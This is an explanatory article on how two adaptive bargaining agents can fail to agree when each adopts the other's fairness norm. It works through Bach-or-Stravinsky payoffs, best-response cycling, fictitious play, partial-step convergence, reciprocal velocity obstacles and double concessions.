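# Mutual accommodation failure: when two bargaining agents each adopt the other's fairness norm

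## Bargaining problems, rival fairness norms and agents that adapt

Mutual accommodation failure is the loss two bargaining agents suffer when each adopts the other's idea of a fair deal, even though they would have agreed if just one of them had done so. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. The problem is one of game theory, and it now matters in practice because developers are building software that negotiates for people and firms.

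Suppose a manufacturer and a shipping firm buy negotiating agents from two different developers, and the agents must choose between two contracts. One produces the larger total gain, most of which goes to the manufacturer. The other produces less and divides it evenly. The manufacturer's agent favors the largest total gain, while the shipping firm's agent favors the best outcome for whichever side gains less. To avoid deadlock, both developers also told their agents to go along with the partner's standard of fairness if it is different but reasonable. In the first round, the agents name different contracts and get no deal. Each then works out which standard the other was using, adopts it, and names the contract the other has just given up, so they again get no deal. If only one agent had switched, they would have agreed and both firms would have gained.

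Agents already bargain with each other over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which the AI company let its Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, with nobody approving individual trades. The agents closed 186 deals. In one exchange over an old folding bicycle, the seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65 after the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference. Splitting the difference is a fairness norm, and neither agent disputed it, perhaps because both ran on the same model, which agents from different developers would not have in common.

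### The running example

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off, and the efficient outcomes together form the Pareto frontier. Both parties therefore want to reach the frontier but prefer different points on it. If they fail to agree, they get the disagreement outcome.

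In a pure coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, nobody minds which side is chosen as long as everyone chooses the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is one obvious cooperative outcome, because both players do better if neither betrays the other than if both do, but each is tempted to betray the other because doing so would leave them better off. Bargainers can end up with nothing even when neither is tempted to cheat.

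The smallest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each chooses B or S without seeing the other's choice. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version with these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

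In the story of the two contracts, player 1 is the manufacturer's agent and B is the contract with the larger total. Any mismatch gives (0, 0), the disagreement outcome. The players can also let a random device they both see, such as a coin, choose the contract, so that they always match. If the device picks B with probability *p*, player 1 averages 2 + 2*p* and player 2 averages 2 − *p*. As *p* runs from 0 to 1, these payoffs trace the frontier, a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1).

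A welfare function is a formula that scores outcomes for both parties together, which gives a way to calculate which point on that line is fair. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, the egalitarian function takes the lower of the two, and the Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
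|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared fair coin | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

So the utilitarian norm selects B, the egalitarian norm selects S, and the Nash norm selects the coin toss. A fair coin is best by the Nash standard because, if *p* is the probability of B, the product of the gains is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at *p* = ½. A fourth rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives the players gains in proportion to the most each could get, here 4 to 2, and also selects (3, 1.5). The players must share one coin toss, because if each tossed its own coin, they would match only half the time and average (1.5, 0.75).

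All four functions are impartial, meaning that the score stays the same if the players swap names. This makes the dispute hard, because someone with no stake in it could defend either the utilitarian answer, which benefits player 1, or the egalitarian one, which benefits player 2. A partner who insists on B may be greedy or may sincerely be a utilitarian, and the other player can't tell which from that choice alone.

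Impartiality rules out some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game whose two equilibria give payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are efficient, but (1, 11) has the lower total, the lower minimum and the wider gap, so player 2 has no impartial ground for demanding it. Further axioms don't settle which of the remaining answers to choose, because each welfare function lacks some property that people find attractive. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions compare one party's payoff directly with the other's, so rescaling one party's units can change the answer. Rescaling doesn't affect the Nash function's answer, but under it a party can end up worse off when there is more to share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky answer can change when an option that nobody was going to take is removed. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft of the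 research by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, adds that experiments on which welfare function people prefer are inconclusive.

Fairness norms conflict much less in symmetric games. A two-player game is symmetric if for every attainable pair of payoffs (*a*, *b*) the pair (*b*, *a*) is also attainable. The ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky is symmetric, with payoffs of (3, 2) for B and (2, 3) for S. A shared fair coin gives each player 2.5. B, S and the coin all total 5, so the utilitarian function ranks them equally, while the egalitarian and Nash functions both rank the coin first. In the asymmetric game, no outcome pays (1, 4) to balance the one that pays (4, 1), so the coin is no longer a neutral midpoint. It becomes a third option that competes with the other two and is supported by its own fairness principle.

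Symmetry determines what is fair, but the players still have to coordinate. Without a shared coin flip to coordinate their choices, the only equilibrium of the symmetric game that treats both players alike has each choosing their own favourite 60 percent of the time. Each then earns 1.2 on average, less than the 2 a player gets by giving in while the other holds firm.

### What a norm is

A welfare function selects an outcome, but an agent also needs to know what to do when its partner does something else. Stastny and colleagues therefore define a norm by three components. The first is a set of compliant policies for each player, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action based on everything the agent has observed so far. The second is a test that checks the history for deviations. The third is a set of punishment policies, which take over when the test finds one. In the repeated version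 of the running example, one norm is that both players always choose B and respond to any deviation by continuing to choose B. This is enough punishment because the deviator earns nothing until it returns to B.

Normative disagreement occurs when two agents follow different norms, each of which can be defended as impartial. The norms are usually different welfare functions, but the definition is deliberately broader because agents can also disagree about which beliefs a reasonable party should act on. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models such a case. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent both want to split the surplus equally but have different estimates of what the item is worth to the buyer. Suppose the item costs $40 to supply. If the seller's agent estimates its value at $100, it will regard $70 as the equal split. If the buyer's agent estimates its value at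 $60, it will regard $50 as the equal split and refuse to pay $70, which exceeds its estimate, so the two fail to trade even though they share a fairness rule.

### How agents with fixed norms fail

The draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues bases its description of the problem on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, a buyer's agent with authority to pay at most $16,000 for a house is in a strong position, unless the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale. A trained agent with one built-in norm resembles the buyer's agent because its training has committed it to a particular trade-off between its own side's interests and its partner's.

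Self-play, which tests an agent only with the partner it learned alongside, will not expose this. Cross-play pairs the agent with a partner from a separate training run. The draft compares the two on the running example, repeated over many rounds. One method it tests is a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an algorithm by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy that it switches to when it detects defection. Some agents maximised the utilitarian sum of payoffs. Others maximised an inequity-averse function, the sum minus a penalty for unequal payoffs, which in this game leads to S.

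Over 40 training runs, the utilitarian agents averaged (3.97, 1.01) in self-play and the inequity-averse agents averaged (2.00, 2.00). Payoffs barely fell in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function, with two separately trained utilitarians earning (3.87, 0.97). Cross-play between a utilitarian and an inequity-averse agent earned (0.00, 0.00), regardless of which player held which norm. One agent kept choosing B and the other kept choosing S, and neither could respond to the mismatch.

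This can happen without anyone writing the norms into the agents. The same draft also tests LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which each learner accounts for how its own updates will shape its partner's learning. LOLA uses no explicit welfare function, yet different runs settled near different points of the frontier, either (4, 1), (2, 2), or, by taking turns, (3, 1.5). Average payoffs fell from (2.69, 1.34) in self-play to (1.30, 0.70) in cross-play, halving the total. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a single cooperative outcome, Stastny and colleagues found that separately trained LOLA agents all cooperated.

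A worse failure occurs when a norm's test for deviation does not distinguish a different standard of fairness from cheating. To study this, Stastny and colleagues built a small grid game in which two players collect coins. They can pick up a "cooperation coin" only by stepping onto it together, and it rewards one of them more than the other. Each can also pick up certain "disagreement coins" alone. The utilitarian optimum is for both players to always go for the cooperation coin. An inequity-averse norm allows the disadvantaged player to sometimes take a disagreement coin as compensation. Some agents classified this as defection and punished it, even though their partner was maximising an impartial welfare function.

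The damage depended heavily on which player held which norm. On a scale where 0 is the disagreement outcome and 1 is the best result by one of the two standards, a utilitarian agent paired with an inequity-averse one scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 in the other. The rules of the game probably explain the gap. An inequity-averse player in the disadvantaged role takes coins, which its utilitarian partner counts as theft. In the advantaged role, it would let its partner take coins, but the partner never tries to, so the norms don't conflict. A disagreement about norms may therefore do no damage for a long time, until someone acts on it. The resulting conflict can also last. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games two agents, each optimal by its own norm, can end up punishing each other permanently.

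All these experiments used small networks, simple games and agents that knew each other's payoffs and could not talk. Results for language models, which can talk, are less clear-cut. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models exchange messages and then buy resources from a common pool for their private projects. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply, both got nothing. Where the models' goals conflicted most, a mixed pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8 percent of the best possible joint reward, against 63.7 percent for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2 percent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The mixed pair overdrew the pool far less often. "Self-play" here means two copies of one general-purpose model that had never practised the game together, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier one. But it is evidence against assuming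 that identical agents will agree and different ones won't.

In this experiment too, fairness habits lowered total earnings, because pairs often defaulted to equal splits when another division would have earned more. In simulated buying and selling, *From Chats to Markets* (2026) likewise found that language models easily reach agreements, but rarely good ones. The most efficient of them, a Claude model, reached the Pareto frontier 21.2 percent of the time, and only 8.5 percent of its results were both efficient and fair. The fairness standard, based on the Nash product, was lenient enough to pass a split of about 72 to 28 on the frontier.

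### Why build agents that adapt

If a fixed norm can leave both sides with nothing, an obvious response is to give the agent several norms. Stastny and colleagues call a policy norm-adaptive if it chooses among several norms based on what it has observed, then follows the one it chose. There must be some possible history after which the policy would follow each norm, so an agent that stores alternatives it would never use does not qualify.

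If its partner won't change its norm, an agent can do no better than to follow that norm, because each norm in the running example is an equilibrium. If player 1 will always choose B, player 2 gets 1 by choosing B and 0 by choosing S. Player 2 may think the result unfair, but holding out would leave it worse off without helping player 1. Stastny and colleagues accordingly built agents that pick a new norm at random when they detect normative disagreement. These agents cooperated far more often than agents with fixed norms, but their flexibility also lets a stubborn partner exploit them.

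Current language models already show some readiness to accommodate, though no one designed it as a response to rival norms. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with information about a partner's preferences represent them accurately and often respond to them in their offers, but do not consistently secure gains on what matters most to their own side. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a second market, in which agents traded books for its employees. According to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times report, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their own users had ranked lower, so that every participant would get one. The article also says that Anthropic is studying what negotiation norms its models should follow when they deal with each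 other.

One agent's norm-adaptiveness does not ensure agreement, however, because agreement depends on both agents. The argument for complying with the partner's norm assumed that the partner would keep following it, and that assumption fails when the partner is also adaptive. Two adaptive agents can swap norms, each taking up the one the other has just left, and they can alternate by repeating the swap round after round. They can also freeze, each waiting because it expects or wants the other to move. Or they can make a double concession, in which each claims only what the other's norm would leave it, so that part of the gain goes unclaimed.

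## How two adapting agents exchange norms and keep missing each other

The simplest way to adapt is to copy the partner's norm if the two norms differed in the last round. In the running example, player 1 (the manufacturer's agent) starts with the utilitarian norm and chooses B, while player 2 (the shipping firm's agent) starts with the egalitarian norm and chooses S. The table shows what happens when both copy and when only player 2 does.

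| Round | Both copy | Payoffs | Only player 2 copies | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, S | 0, 0 | B, S | 0, 0 |
| 2 | S, B | 0, 0 | B, B | 4, 1 |
| 3 | B, S | 0, 0 | B, B | 4, 1 |
| 4 | S, B | 0, 0 | B, B | 4, 1 |

If only one agent copies the other's norm, the two agree from the second round on. If only player 2 copies, player 1 earns 36 over ten rounds and player 2 earns 9. If only player 1 copies, both choose S from the second round on and earn 18 each. When both copy, they earn nothing however long they play. In every second round, the manufacturer's agent also names the contract that suits the shipping firm, and the shipping firm's agent names the one that suits the manufacturer.

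The norm-adaptive agents of Stastny and colleagues can stop swapping norms, because an agent that redraws its norm at random may draw the one it already had. But copying is a natural rule for a designer to choose, since it is the most profitable reply to a partner who will repeat its last choice. When all players reply this way at once, game theorists call it simultaneous best response, and they have long known that it can cycle.

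### Why the pair stays mirrored

A better memory would not necessarily help, even if each agent kept a full record of its own choices and its partner's. After the first round, player 1 has chosen B and seen S, while player 2 has chosen S and seen B. If both agents use the same deterministic rule, and the rule treats the two norms alike, so that swapping B and S in the record swaps the agent's next choice, then they will choose opposite norms in the second round. Their records will still be identical except that B and S are swapped, so they will choose opposite norms again in the third round and in every later one.

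In any round, two mirrored agents either both switch norms or both stay. If they switch every round, they alternate between the two norms. If each expects the other to switch, both can stay frozen where they are. A rule such as "hold out for three rounds, then give in" mixes staying and switching, but the agents' norms still differ in every round.

Computer scientists call the same obstacle the symmetry-breaking problem. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identical processors connected in a ring, all running the same deterministic program, cannot be sure of electing a single leader. If they start in the same state and move in step, they stay in the same state, so if one declares itself leader, they all do. The processors can break the symmetry if they have different identity numbers or can toss coins.

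Bargainers can escape in similar ways. If player 1 reconsiders its norm only in even rounds and player 2 only in odd ones, player 1 moves to S in the second round and finds player 2 still there. If each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, exactly one of them will switch half the time. If the two run different rules, for example because the developers have agreed which agent adapts, one moves and the other stays. A rule that favours one norm when in doubt also works, as long as both agents have it. The payoffs in the running example are not mirror images, so the agents could use them to tell B from S, but agents that simply copy each other's norms don't.

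*Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) shows that timing can determine whether adapting players reach agreement. Each player on a network proposes a frequency to each of its neighbours and wants the proposals to match. When players revise their proposals one at a time, they always converge. When they all revise at once, they can fall into a cycle in which each player proposes a higher frequency to exactly those neighbours who are proposing a lower one to her. Every proposal returns to its starting value after two rounds.

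According to *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026), best responses often cycle indefinitely in two-player games with random payoffs, even when the players take turns. Random payoffs need not reward matching, but the payoffs in the running example do, so one agent's move is enough to end the mismatch.

### Missing each other in larger games

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) prove in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that, with two players, the swap is the typical result even when there are many options. In their model, both players have a large number of actions, and a single random function determines both players' payoffs, so their interests coincide. Each player repeatedly makes the best reply to the other's last action. If the number of actions is large enough, the pair enters a cycle of length two within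 log ε / log(3/4) steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, that means at least a 95 percent chance within about ten steps.

The cycle has the same structure as the swap. It alternates between two mismatched pairs of actions, (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′), where the crossed pairs (*a*, *b*′) and (*a*′, *b*) are both equilibria. Each player plays its part of a different equilibrium, then both switch to the one the other was playing. This happens even though neither would lose by agreeing with the other about which equilibrium is better, so the failure doesn't require a conflict of interest. With three or more players, simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues usually reached an equilibrium instead, and did so more reliably as the number of actions grew.

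### Agents that remember past rounds

A copier reacts only to the last round. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, each player assumes that its partner draws every choice from a fixed mix, estimates that mix from all past rounds, and makes the best reply to it. In the running example, if player 1 expects player 2 to choose B with probability *q*, it prefers B when 4*q* exceeds 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* is above ⅓. Player 2 prefers B only if it expects player 1 to choose B with probability above ⅔. Starting from a mismatch, they play as follows.

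| Round | Choices | Player 2's share of B so far | Player 1's share of B so far | Best replies next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, S | 0 | 1 | S, B |
| 2 | S, B | ½ | ½ | B, S |
| 3 | B, S | ⅓ | ⅔ | both indifferent |

After the third round, the outcome depends on how the players handle indifference. If each returns to its original norm, the same three rounds repeat forever and the players never match. Player 1 chooses B two thirds of the time and player 2 chooses it one third of the time, the same frequencies as in the game's mixed equilibrium. Two players who chose independently with those frequencies would match in four rounds out of nine and earn 4/3 and 2/3 on average, but these two earn nothing because their choices are always opposite.

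Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms*, call this weak learning, meaning that the players' average behavior approaches an equilibrium that they never play. They give an example from the economist Peyton Young in which a mismatch in the first round leads to a mismatch in every later one. Anyone who judged such a pair by the long-run frequencies of their actions would conclude that they had learned to play the game.

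If the players instead toss a coin when they are indifferent, they match half the time, and once matched they stay matched. In the running example they are indifferent before every third round, starting with the fourth, so the chance that they are still missing each other after round ten is one in eight. Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove that players who remember everything and break ties at random will almost surely coordinate in almost every game of this kind. Their main proof excludes games in which the two players' equilibrium mixes are mirror images, such as the running example, but they add that the result still holds for these games if payoffs and starting beliefs are rational numbers, because the players will then reach ties. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) uses the same random tie-breaking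 to guarantee that agents with a common goal eventually coordinate.

Players with short memories can do worse. If each remembers only the last two rounds, no tie arises in the running example. From suitable starting beliefs, the players choose (B, S) twice, then (S, B) once, and repeat. Each holds out for its own norm for two rounds, then both give in together. Sela and Herreiner show that for any finite memory there are games in which such a cycle can go on forever. They call the condition "similar and opposite preferences", meaning that each player favours a different equilibrium by about the same ratio. With a memory of two rounds, the preferences need only be opposite. However strongly a player prefers its own norm, it gives in only when its partner has held out in both of the rounds it remembers, so the two give in at the same time. With a longer memory, a player whose preference is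 much weaker than its partner's can give in first, and then they agree.

A difference in memory also helps. Sela and Herreiner prove that a player with full memory and a player with a short one almost surely end up coordinating in every two-option coordination game. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young (1996) find that players also coordinate in the long run if they eventually forget old rounds and sometimes make small random departures. Forgetting alone is not enough, since players with a two-round memory can still fail to coordinate.

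Mirroring can also hurt agents that need to make different choices. *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (2010) describes two radio transmitters that both use fictitious play. If they start with matching beliefs, they choose the same channel, both switch to the other, and keep switching together forever. They can end up with less than they would get in the game's worst equilibrium.

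### When the parties care which norm wins

The parallel with processors and radio transmitters is limited because bargainers care how the symmetry is broken. Any processor in a ring can serve as leader, so any way of breaking the symmetry works. In bargaining, player 1 gets 2 more under B than under S, while player 2 gets half as much.

With remedies such as turn-taking, the outcome depends on who reconsiders first. Both players settle on S if player 1 does, and on B if player 2 does. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues cite a similar result for their random games with shared interests, where the equilibrium reached by taking turns depends largely on who moves first. In bargaining, the agent that moves first makes the concession, so each would rather wait for the other. If both can delay, their timing becomes identical again and the symmetry returns.

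Conflicting preferences can also keep a whole population from coordinating. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, model two large populations whose members meet at random. Each newcomer watches a sample of opponents and chooses the best reply. If everyone on a given side watches the same number of opponents, and that number is more than one, the populations almost always end up coordinating. But if half the newcomers on each side watch one opponent and half watch five, and each side values its preferred agreement five times as much as the other agreement, then from almost any start the populations settle into a state where about 53 percent of pairs fail to coordinate.

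Arigapudi and colleagues prove that populations converge on miscoordination from almost every starting point only if the two sides prefer different outcomes. Their model suggests that variety among agents does not always help. When two agents always negotiate with each other, a difference between them can stop them swapping norms, but a market where every negotiation is with a stranger may stay uncoordinated because its members learn in different ways.

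### Moving part of the way

So far, an agent could only keep its norm or replace it. Many norms lie on a scale, and an agent can then move part of the way. Let *x* and *y* be the two agents' positions. If the first agent moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the second, while the second moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the first, the new positions are *x* + *a*(*y* − *x*) and *y* + *b*(*x* − *y*). Subtracting one from the other gives

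new gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × old gap.

In the running example, we can place the players on a scale *p*, the probability that a shared random device picks B. Player 1 starts at 1 and player 2 at 0. Suppose they move by equal fractions.

| Fraction each moves | Gap multiplied by | Positions in the next three rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | Permanent swap |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | (0.25, 0.75), (0.63, 0.38), (0.44, 0.56) | Shrinking alternation |
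| 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5), then no change | They meet at once |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25), (0.63, 0.38), (0.56, 0.44) | Gradual approach |

A negative multiplier means that the agents have passed each other. Each tries to close the gap alone, so their combined moves exceed it. If neither moves past its partner's position, the gap shrinks every round unless both agents stay put or both move the whole way. Permanent alternation therefore requires complete accommodation on both sides. Near-complete accommodation can still delay agreement for many rounds. If each agent moves 90 percent of the way, they need 21 rounds to bring the gap below 1 percent of its original size, and they may lose a deal in each of those rounds if they need an almost exact match.

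The fractions also determine who gains. From these starting points, the agents end at *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). When they move equally, they end at the shared fair coin, with payoffs of (3, 1.5). If player 1 moves a quarter of the way and player 2 three quarters, they still meet in one step, but at *p* = 0.75, where the payoffs are (3.5, 1.25). Reversing the fractions gives (2.5, 1.75). Any pair of fractions that sums to 1 removes the disagreement in one round, and the agent with the smaller fraction gets a higher payoff than it would if both moved equally.

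Converging on a norm also helps only if it brings the agents' choices together, which depends on the scale they adjust. Suppose that instead of moving *p*, they blend their welfare functions, with each maximising *w* times the sum of payoffs plus (1 − *w*) times the lower payoff. Player 1 starts at *w* = 1 and player 2 at *w* = 0. On the frontier, the sum is 4 + *p* and the lower payoff is 2 − *p*, so the blended score rises with *p* when *w* is above one half and falls when it is below. An agent at 0.51 therefore demands B just as firmly as one at 1. If each agent moves a quarter of the way toward the other's weight every round, their weights approach one half from opposite sides but never cross it, so player 1 keeps choosing B and player 2 keeps choosing S. If each moves three quarters of the way, both weights cross one half every round, and the agents keep swapping B and S.

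### Robots that take half the avoidance

Roboticists met the same problem and developed a solution based on the half step. Suppose two robots are heading straight for each other. Each computes its "velocity obstacle", the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other robot kept its current velocity, and picks a velocity outside that set. As van den Berg, Lin and Manocha explain in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, both robots swerve at once. Their old velocities then look safe again, and because those lead straight to their goals, both robots turn back onto a collision course. They oscillate like this even if they have chosen compatible sides to pass on.

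To fix this, each robot chooses the average of its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle. It does half of the avoiding and relies on the other robot to do the rest. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that if each robot takes the nearest velocity this rule allows, both pass on the same side without colliding. The robots do not turn back, because under the new calculation their old velocities would still lead to a collision. The shares can also be unequal, with one robot taking α and the other 1 − α, which corresponds to *a* + *b* = 1. In simulations, hundreds of agents used the method to navigate dense crowds without communicating.

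*NH-TTC* (2019), a later framework for robots with more complicated movement, uses the same solution. When each robot takes full responsibility for avoiding a collision, the robots alternate between avoiding it and heading for their goals. Moving each robot's controls only halfway to the new optimum smooths the paths. The half step also works against an obstacle that does not respond, though it takes a few time steps instead of one. Similarly, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, the gap formula halves the remaining gap each round. A half-stepping agent thus adapts more slowly to a fixed partner but avoids swapping norms with an adaptive one.

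Half steps determine how far each robot should swerve, but not always in which direction. In practice, robots steer towards their goals rather than staying as close as possible to their current velocities, and a third robot may be in the way. *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, points out that two robots may then fail to agree on a side and start a "reciprocal dance", like two people in a corridor who keep stepping the same way, which in extreme configurations can last forever. Their method designates a correct side based on the robots' relative motion. A robot that tries to pass on the wrong side must do all the avoiding, while one that chooses the correct side can assume the other will do half.

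Choosing between contracts B and S without a shared coin is more like choosing a side than choosing how far to swerve, because there is no contract halfway between them. If each agent separately moves to a fifty-fifty chance of naming B, they match only half the time. The half step needs a middle outcome that the agents can reach together, such as a price, a percentage or a jointly observed lottery. Robots also have an easier task because a small detour is about equally inconvenient whichever way they go. If each robot strongly preferred that the other swerve, each would have a reason to claim a smaller share than α = ½, and if their shares added up to less than 1, they would not swerve enough to avoid colliding.

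### Cases where mutual adaptation works

Mutual adaptation often succeeds, and two simulation studies suggest why. *Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning* (Liu, Tsang and Kelly, 2026) simulates pairs of players learning to use words in the same way. Each player has prototypes, such as its idea of a typical cup and a typical bowl, represented as points in a seven-dimensional space. In each round, both players see the same object and name it after their nearest prototype. If one says "cup" and the other says "bowl", each moves its prototype for its partner's word a little closer to the object. "Adaptive" players always move the prototype the same fraction of the way, while "non-adaptive" players take smaller steps over time.

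The adaptive pairs came closer together and did so sooner. The average distance between players' prototypes fell from about 1.2 to 0.747 for players who moved 1 percent of the way each time, 0.63 for those who moved 5 percent, and 0.62 for those who moved 10 percent. More adaptation helped, but increasing it from 5 to 10 percent made little difference. The adaptive players' prototypes also kept shifting. Liu and colleagues found that non-adaptive players were more likely to conclude early that they understood each other, after giving the same names to enough objects in a row, even though their concepts were further apart.

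These players met some of the conditions for a swap, since both members of a pair used the same deterministic rule and updated at the same time, but their small steps made a swap unlikely. If they had moved the whole way, the player who said "cup" would have placed its bowl prototype on the object, and the player who said "bowl" would have placed its cup prototype there. They would then have exchanged words when shown the object again. With steps of 1 to 10 percent, one disagreement seldom reverses a classification, and the next object is a different one. The players also started from random prototypes instead of mirrored ones, and they moved towards an object that they could both see and that stayed fixed while they adjusted. A partner's norm, by contrast, may have changed by the time the other agent adopts it.

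Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, had three agents learn social norms by watching each other. In their simulated world, the agents could pick apples, clean a river and pay each other. They considered 68 possible norms, such as not taking the last apples in an area or cleaning the river when it became too dirty. Each agent assumed that the others already followed a shared set of norms, and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each norm after seeing what the others did. Over 300 steps, the average belief in some norms rose gradually, then sharply towards unanimity.

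The assumption was false, because the agents had no shared set of norms at the start. Copying agents make a similar mistake when they treat an adapting partner as fixed, but here it did no lasting damage. Beliefs built up over many observations, so no single action could reverse them. The agents also chose which norms to follow at random, in proportion to their beliefs, and chose again every ten steps. They had different roles (cleaner, farmer and "egalitarian") and started out doubtful about every norm rather than committed to rival ones. Most of the norms were also compatible, so an agent could start following a rule about the river without giving up a rule about apples, whereas an agent that adopts B has to give up S.

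Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that many of the norms their agents converged on were "silly", serving no purpose, and they suspect that the agents' built-in reluctance to break norms helped to stabilise them. The agents in both studies also had little reason to resist their partners' version. Liu and colleagues' players earned most when their words matched, whichever word it was, and they updated by a fixed rule anyway. By contrast, a firm's negotiating agent gives up money when it converges on its partner's norm, and it can keep more by taking smaller steps than its partner does.

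## How two concessions leave part of the gain unclaimed

Two agents that must name the same contract lose the whole deal when each adopts the other's norm. Agents lose less when they are dividing something and each only has to state how much it wants. Suppose two agents have 100 units of gain to divide, and each starts with a norm that gives it 60 units and the other agent 40. If both keep their own norms, their claims total 120, which is more than is available. If one agent adopts the other's norm, the claims total exactly 100. If both do, each claims only 40, and 20 units go unclaimed.

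This is a double concession. In general, suppose agent 1 starts with a norm that gives payoffs (*x*₁, *x*₂), and agent 2 with one that gives (*y*₁, *y*₂). Once each has taken up the other's norm, agent 1 claims *y*₁ and agent 2 claims *x*₂. As long as each norm favoured the agent that started with it, each agent now claims the lower of the two payoffs that the norms offer it:

outcome = (min(*x*₁, *y*₁), min(*x*₂, *y*₂)).

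The payoffs from a double concession lie inside the Pareto frontier. If both agents followed either norm together, one would get more and the other would get the same. In the running example, the norms give (4, 1) and (2, 2), which total 5 and 4. If the agents claimed payoffs instead of naming contracts, a double concession would give them (2, 1), which totals 3.

Agents that move only part of the way can also concede too much. If agent 1 moves a fraction *a* of the way from 60 to 40, and agent 2 a fraction *b*, their claims total 120 − 20(*a* + *b*). They claim exactly 100 when *a* + *b* = 1, which is also the condition for two agents on a scale to meet in one step. When *a* + *b* is greater than 1, they leave 20(*a* + *b* − 1) units unclaimed. For example, if each moves three quarters of the way, each claims 45 and 10 units are left. With these norms, the loss can't exceed 20 units, the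 distance between them, so agents with similar norms can lose only a little from a double concession.

### When each agent receives what it claimed

Whether the agents lose the 20 units depends on the bargaining procedure. They lose them in the Nash demand game, which Kıbrıs (2008) describes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of bargaining theory. Each player names a payoff without seeing the other's demand. If the two demands are feasible together, each player receives what it named. If not, in the simplest version, both get the disagreement outcome, which is zero here.

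| | Agent 2 claims 60 | Agent 2 claims 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 claims 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| Agent 1 claims 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

Accommodation is safer in the demand game than in the game with two contracts. In the demand game, an agent that claims 40 gets 40 whatever its partner does, whereas in the game with two contracts, an agent that adopts its partner's norm gets nothing if the partner switches too. Two cautious agents are therefore more likely to accommodate each other in the demand game. But the double concession is not an equilibrium, since either agent could have claimed 60 and received it.

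In Nash's own version, incompatible demands lead to disagreement only with some probability. Kıbrıs reports that as this probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the division with the highest product of gains, which here is (50, 50). This result applies when each player makes the best reply to the other's demand, but an agent that claims what a norm prescribes may claim less than it could get.

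If the agents play repeatedly, the outcome depends largely on what they can observe. Suppose each sees the other's last claim and replies to it. After both claim 40, each sees room for 60 and claims it, so they deadlock and get nothing. Each then retreats to 40 and the cycle repeats, with each averaging 20 per round. If each agent sees only its own payoff, it can't tell that anything went wrong, because it asked for 40 and got 40. The agents may then leave 20 units unclaimed in every round. A mismatch over contracts is easier to detect because it gives a payoff of zero.

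Negotiators sometimes accept an outcome inside the frontier to deter unfair claims, as *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* recommends. A double concession does not serve this purpose, because neither agent claimed too much.

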